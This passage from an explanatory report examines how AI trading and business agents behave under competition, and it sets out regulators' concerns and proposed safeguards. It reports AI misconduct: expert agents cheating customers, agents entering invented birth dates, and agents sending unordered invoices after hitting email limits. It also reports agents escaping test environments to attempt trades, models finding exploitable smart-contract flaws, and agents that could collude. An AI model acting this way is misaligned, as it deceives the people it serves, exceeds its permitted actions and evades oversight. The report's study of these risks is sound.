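*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) came closer to the sequence that the drift claim describes. In each market, four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds, all running on GPT-5.1. Like car mechanics, the experts knew what was wrong when the customers didn't. Half of the customers' problems were big and half were small. A big repair cost the expert 6 and fixed either kind, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only small problems. An expert could cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging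 for a big repair after doing a small one.

Competition drove prices down over the rounds, which should have made honesty harder. Suppose an expert charges 8 for a big repair. Doing the work properly earns 2, and doing a small repair instead earns 6. If competition pushes the price down to 3, an honest expert loses 3 on the job, while one who does the small repair still earns 1.

Yet the experts' tendency to cheat stayed stable as prices fell. They were inclined to cheat from the beginning, so cheating may have had little room to increase. Their goals affected cheating much more than falling prices did. Experts told to care about everyone's total gains rarely cheated, even though their prices were very low. Those told to avoid unequal outcomes almost never did too little, but they did unnecessary work more often.

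### Selection for cheap agents

In all these experiments, the agents knew about a rival or a customer, or learned from an audience's choices. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, competitive pressure acted only through selection.

Selection was severe in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from the same one of the original 20 agents, which didn't happen in any run of the neutral version. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, but the average agent was still losing 60 a round. The surviving prompts had become instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator".

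Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral version, so the link comes from how the model does arithmetic. This link means that cutting costs can be dangerous, even though it looks like one of the safest responses to thin margins. If a trading firm with 20 agents keeps replacing the most expensive ones with copies of the cheapest, and the cheapest save money by skipping checks on the counterparty or the size of a trade, the firm will end up with agents that rarely make these checks. Its owners may believe they have only made the business more efficient. Whether checks and costs are linked this closely in real trading agents is an open question, since Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they already expected longer answers to be more accurate.

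### Separating rivals from low profits

The six experiments put different kinds of pressure on their agents:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Did profits fall first? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches to an audience | Training on the preferred pitch | No | Adaptation through training |
| Bidding Arena | One rewrite of the instructions | Most agents had lost a bid | Adaptation |
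| Fake products | Bad news and guarantees | No | Response to messages and rules |
| Invented product features | How many merchants sold the same goods, and penalties for lying | Not measured when rivals were added | Adaptation to rivals' listings |
| Expert repairs | Goals and market rules | Prices fell over the rounds | Little change in cheating |
| Arithmetic markets | The payment rule | No, the average agent lost money from the start in the token market | Selection |

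Only the experiment with invented features varied competition directly, and it found more deception with more competition. The experiment with repairs found little change in cheating as competition lowered prices. The two results are compatible if models respond mainly to what they see rivals do, rather than to the profit they lose to them. A merchant can read a rival's listing and try to outdo it, but it may ignore a slow decline in its margin.

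All six experiments measure deception or the quality of work. None gives agents a choice between a safe trade and a risky one, so they can't show whether agents turn to directional bets or borrow more. An experiment on financial risk would also need to separate the presence of rivals from low profits, which usually arrive together. It could do this with four groups:

| | Safe trade earns 10 a day | Safe trade earns 1 a day |
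|---|---|---|
| No rivals | Normal level of risk | Effect of low profits alone |
| Nine rivals | Effect of rivals alone | Both together, as in the drift claim |

Each day, every agent would choose between the safe trade and a bet that gains or loses 20 with equal chance. The bet earns nothing on average, so an agent that maximises its average profit should refuse it in all four groups. If agents bet more often in both groups with low profits, the shortage of profit would be the likely cause. If they bet more often in both groups with rivals, they would more likely be trying to come first. The researchers would have to keep the wording of the instructions identical, since a single message may have changed how the sellers in Lei and colleagues' study behaved without changing their incentives.

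## AI agents trading with real money, and what regulators expect of them

By late 2026, AI agents were trading in several live markets, mostly within narrow limits. Nobody can hold the number of rivals fixed in these markets the way an experimenter can, but the losses and penalties are real.

### How much agents trade on their own

Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, expects trading through agents to be "the norm" by 2028, with the turning point in 2027 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). In September 2026 the broker Robinhood gave its roughly 29 million users access to trading agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By late that month more than 150,000 customers, or about 0.5% of users, had opened accounts for them, though some of those accounts may hold little money or rarely trade.

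Professional traders are more sceptical. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that they expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in the job for a while. Both sides have an interest in their forecasts, since Svanevik sells crypto trading tools and the traders want to keep their jobs. Both may be right, because handing a personal crypto account to an agent is much easier than handing over a large fund's orders.

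A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority supports the sceptics, at least for now. The two regulators published the results in October, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports them. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so at most 2% of these firms let an agent trade with broad autonomy.

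### Prediction markets and a trading contest

Prediction markets would be a good place to look for drift toward riskier strategies, because arbitrage, forecasting and market making all use the same simple contracts. A "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" costs $0.45 and "no" costs $0.52, a bot can buy both for $0.97 and gain $0.03 before fees. The bot takes some inventory risk, since the price of "no" might jump to $0.56 before the second purchase. A bot that buys only "yes" because it estimates a 55% chance of the event is making a directional bet. A market-making bot might offer to buy "yes" at $0.44 and sell it at $0.46.

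Oriol Saguillo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket, a large prediction market, in the year to April 2025. That yearly total doesn't show how fast the profits shrank or what the bots did next. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers could check whether accounts that once bought matching pairs later bought only one side, and whether their margins fell first.

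In October 2025, the startup Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, the best-known contest between AI traders, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek's model 5%. The other models had lost money, with losses of 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45% for Grok 4, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GPT-5. The models often used leverage of 10 to 1 or more, but the contest can't show a shift to riskier strategies as easy profits run out.

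These strategies were risky, but the models' task was directional trading. They had no safe arbitrage to begin with, so competition could not have forced them to give it up. Each model also had only one run, and with that much leverage the ranking depends heavily on luck.

### Agents that run real businesses

Andon Labs, which runs the vending-machine simulations, published a test with real customers on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules, which banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. The range of losses below comes from Andon Labs' own figures for each business:

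| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. The misconduct Faisal describes was fairly minor. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date. None of the businesses had a safe profit to lose, and they sold different things, from funeral programmes to permit reports for builders, so they hardly competed for customers.

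An earlier test with fewer rules went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. One of them, Qwen 3.8, offered paid audits of software projects and advertised them by email. When it reached its email provider's limit, it paid for a second provider, which temporarily blocked it after 113 more messages. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered, because the payment company Stripe would email the invoices itself. Grok 4.5 did the same with $81 of invoices after reaching its own email limit. The testers cancelled all the invoices, and none of the models earned anything from a customer in 72 hours.

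This resembles drift in one respect, since the same agents moved to a worse method after the old one stopped working. But the old method had never made a profit, and it stopped working because of an email limit, not a rival. The usual response was close to quitting, as almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours.

### When theft costs less than trading

An agent can also make money on a blockchain by stealing it. Decentralised exchanges and lending services run on programs called smart contracts, which hold large sums and carry out any instruction their code accepts, so a flaw in the code can expose the money. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI models could find such flaws. They tested the models on simulated copies of real contracts, so nobody lost money. Among 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 found two that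 it could have exploited for a total of $3,694. Running the model cost $3,476, so the profit would have been $218.

Theft was therefore barely profitable on new contracts at that time, but the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Such thin margins also depend heavily on the cost of searching. If the search had cost a tenth as much, the same two flaws would have made a profit of about $3,350.

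Cheaper theft could lead an agent to steal even if its arbitrage still paid well. In the franchise-value example, an agent with a safe profit of 10 turned down any gamble whose extra gain was below 18. If better models raise the expected gain from theft from 5 to 20, that agent steals even though its safe profit is still 10. If competition had already cut the safe profit to 1, an expected gain of 2 would be enough. Cheaper theft and shrinking arbitrage profits can therefore act together, and a rise in theft by trading bots would not by itself show that arbitrage had run out. Some operators might find it easy to move from arbitrage to theft, because arbitrage bots already read contracts' code and simulate transactions before sending them.

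Thieves can also face competition, since only one can empty a given contract and its developers can use the same models to repair it first. Connor Howe, founder of the blockchain software company Enso, told Ang that AI testing would eventually make the system "more bulletproof", but that may take time. Ido Ben-Natan of the security company Blockaid said in the same article that there were "tons more hacks".

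Agents have also tried to trade when there was no evident shortage of profit. According to the research lab Transluce, agents repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades on the cryptocurrency exchange Quidax on September 19 and 20, 2026. Ang places this among several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. Poor containment seems to explain the attempted trades better than competition does.

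### What the Bank of England expects

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a danger similar to the one in the drift claim in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. He said that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock", as Milliken (2024) reported in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*. Suppose an agent has bet that a price will fall, and bad news lowers it from 100 to 96. The agent knows that many funds must sell at 95. If it sells enough to push the price to 95, the funds' selling might lower it to 90, and the agent would profit from the whole fall. This is manipulation, but the agent would do it because it is profitable, whether or not safer trades are still profitable too.

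According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) covers banks' and insurers' use of AI in their main decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The paper also warns that a model might learn that it can profit from crises and act to make them more likely.

In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. That month the committee as a whole still considered the use of agents in critical financial functions limited, but it wanted safeguards to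 develop as firms gave agents more authority.

Detecting collusion requires different evidence from detecting a loss of liquidity. The simulated speculators traded less and earned steadier profits when they colluded, so a market can look calm while agents are colluding. Liquidity fails when market makers withdraw together. If ten agents normally offer to buy 1,000 shares each and nine of them stop after a sudden fall, an investor who needs to sell 5,000 shares can sell only 1,000 near the current price.

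Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has focused on agents that react in the same way at the same time. After a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, Breeden told the committee in an April 2026 letter that the Bank would test for this "herding" (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Breeden (2026) spoke again about AI and financial stability in Sintra, Portugal, in June. According to Constantin's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Breeden thought trading agents might need new regulation.

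The Bank's main experiment is Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements. AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. If the researchers also varied how much the agents could earn from safe trades, they could directly test the claim that agents drift toward riskier strategies when easy profits run out.

### Many agents selling at once

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) uses a simulation to show how AI agents could deepen a crash without any of them manipulating prices or breaking a rule. Each agent manages an ordinary client's savings and checks every day whether the client is taking too much risk. Half of the agents follow a volatility rule. If a client's target volatility is 12% a year and the measured volatility of their investments rises from 12% to 24%, the rule halves their holding of shares. Three agents in ten follow a loss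 rule, which halves the holding once the client is down more than 15% from the peak.

The agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so many of them have to sell together. Their selling lowers prices and raises measured volatility, which makes more agents sell. In the model, the fall that the agents cause is

fall = daily volatility × √(selling the market has not yet absorbed),

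where the selling is a multiple of a normal day's trading. With daily volatility of 1.2%, selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers prices by 0.6%. If volatility has doubled and the agents sell a full day's volume, prices fall by 2.4%. Because of the square root, four times as much selling only doubles the fall, which stops the spiral from running away.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the market over five days. When agents managed 1% of the market, the fall exceeded 0.62% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Speed explained part of the fall. With 5% of the market, the agents caused a fall about 1.8 times as large as automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. That ratio has a wide margin of error, at plus or minus 0.79.

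Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, shares in the model fell by 39.7%, and the agents deepened the fall by a further 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they slightly reduced the fall, because they sold early and began to buy back before prices reached the bottom. The danger in this model is therefore mainly in fast crashes.

One result is surprising. If most clients' agents run on the same company's model, they might be expected to sell together more often. Kohli's formula for the number of truly independent opinions in a very large population of agents is

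*N* = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *H*)].

Here *h* is the part of an agent's opinion that depends on its own client, *r* is the part of a model's opinion that all companies' models share, and *H* measures how concentrated the market for models is. If *h* = 0.4, *r* = 0.48 and *H* = 0.66 (the concentration of the consumer chatbot market in September 2026), *N* is about 2, so millions of agents have only as much variety of opinion as two investors. Even if no company had a large share of the market, *N* would rise only to 3.5.

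Yet the market-wide falls were no larger when more agents used the same model. An agent with a low opinion of one share usually sells it to buy another, so agents with the same opinions crowd into particular shares without much selling across the whole market. The shared risk rules do cause market-wide selling. Concentration mattered when one company's model went wrong. False bad news that reached only the dominant model, used by about 80% of agents, lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equally popular models.

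The mechanism is more convincing than the exact numbers. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the market consists of 20 large American companies. The share that agents manage is an assumption, because data on real agents' trades don't yet exist at scale. The model also leaves out arbitrageurs, who might soften the falls by buying when prices drop too far or deepen them by selling ahead of the agents.

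Each agent in the model sells to cut its client's risk, and the combined selling harms everyone who holds shares, much as the hurried sales of August 2007 harmed funds with similar holdings. No agent loses a safe profit or looks for a riskier strategy.

### Which responses the safeguards would block

The safeguards that regulators and researchers have proposed for AI traders work against different responses to competition:

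| Safeguard | What it could block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on leverage | Restoring an old return with borrowed money | Unborrowed bets, manipulation and collusion |
| Limit on losses | Continuing a losing bet | Misconduct that makes money; many agents may sell at once |
| Monitoring of correlated positions | Crowding, if someone acts on the warning | Misconduct by a single agent |
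| Kill switch | Any conduct that someone notices in time | Conduct that looks normal |
| Operator liability | Manipulation, rule-breaking and explicit collusion | Lawful bets and most tacit collusion |

A leverage limit would have helped most in the hedge fund cases. It has little effect on a manipulator, which may need only a small position in one market to profit in another. It could also push agents towards more speculative trades. The American panel on LTCM feared that capital requirements could have the same side effect.

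Loss limits protect the operator, but like the account resets described earlier, they can give an agent a reason to gamble. Suppose the operator shuts down an agent once it has lost 10, and the agent's score can't fall below −10. At −9, an overnight bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 5 either raises the score by 5 or lowers it by only 1. The bet is worth 2 on average to the agent but 0 to the operator, who bears the full loss of 5 if it fails. Counting the full loss in the agent's score would remove this incentive.

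The timing of forced sales also matters. Kohli found that giving clients' risk rules different settings reduced the agents' worst market-wide falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on agents' total trading on heavy days reduced the falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Using models from more companies had no effect. Different settings helped mainly with volatility rules, while slower selling worked better for loss rules, so a loss limit should specify how fast to sell as well as when.

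To monitor correlated positions, a supervisor needs to know what agents are doing across many firms. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' combined trading, the market's volatility and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. Kohli simulated 240 markets with widely different settings and held some out for testing. In those, the index explained 56% of the variation in later market falls, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and the concentration of AI companies explained none. To keep clients' trades private, firms could report only totals with random noise added.

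Such an index is poorly suited to detecting collusion, because the two speculators in the earlier example held matching positions whether they competed or acted as a cartel. To tell the difference, a supervisor would have to know how much they would have traded under competition, which is much harder to observe.

According to Banking Exchange, Breeden has raised the possibility of circuit breakers or "kill switches" that let a firm halt its agents. These work better for a single faulty agent than in a general panic, because if many firms switch off their market-making agents in the same minute, they cause the loss of liquidity that Hall warned about. Changing the market's design can remove some bad incentives without stopping anyone from trading. For example, batch auctions might remove the incentive for sniping.

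Liability can replace some of the deterrent that competition takes away. Suppose an agent or its operator also has to pay a penalty *F* whenever misconduct fails. The limit on the extra gain it will turn down becomes

*g* ≤ (1 − *s*) × (*d* × *V* + *F*).

With the earlier values and a safe profit of 1, the limit was 1.8, so the agent accepted a gamble worth 3. A penalty of 10 raises the limit to 3.8, so the agent declines the same gamble. A penalty of 81 raises it to 18, the same limit as when the safe profit was 10. Unlike franchise value, the penalty doesn't shrink when rivals arrive. But it works only if someone detects the misconduct and the operator can pay. A deposit in advance could ensure that the operator can pay, as the staked guarantees did for sellers of fake products.

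The law also has to identify the operator. This may be simple inside a trading firm, since Global Trading reported that Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong. It is harder when a customer gives a general instruction, a broker supplies the account and an AI company supplies the model. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee considered accountability, liability and compensation for such trades unresolved. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system placed an order, whom it represented and what authority it had.
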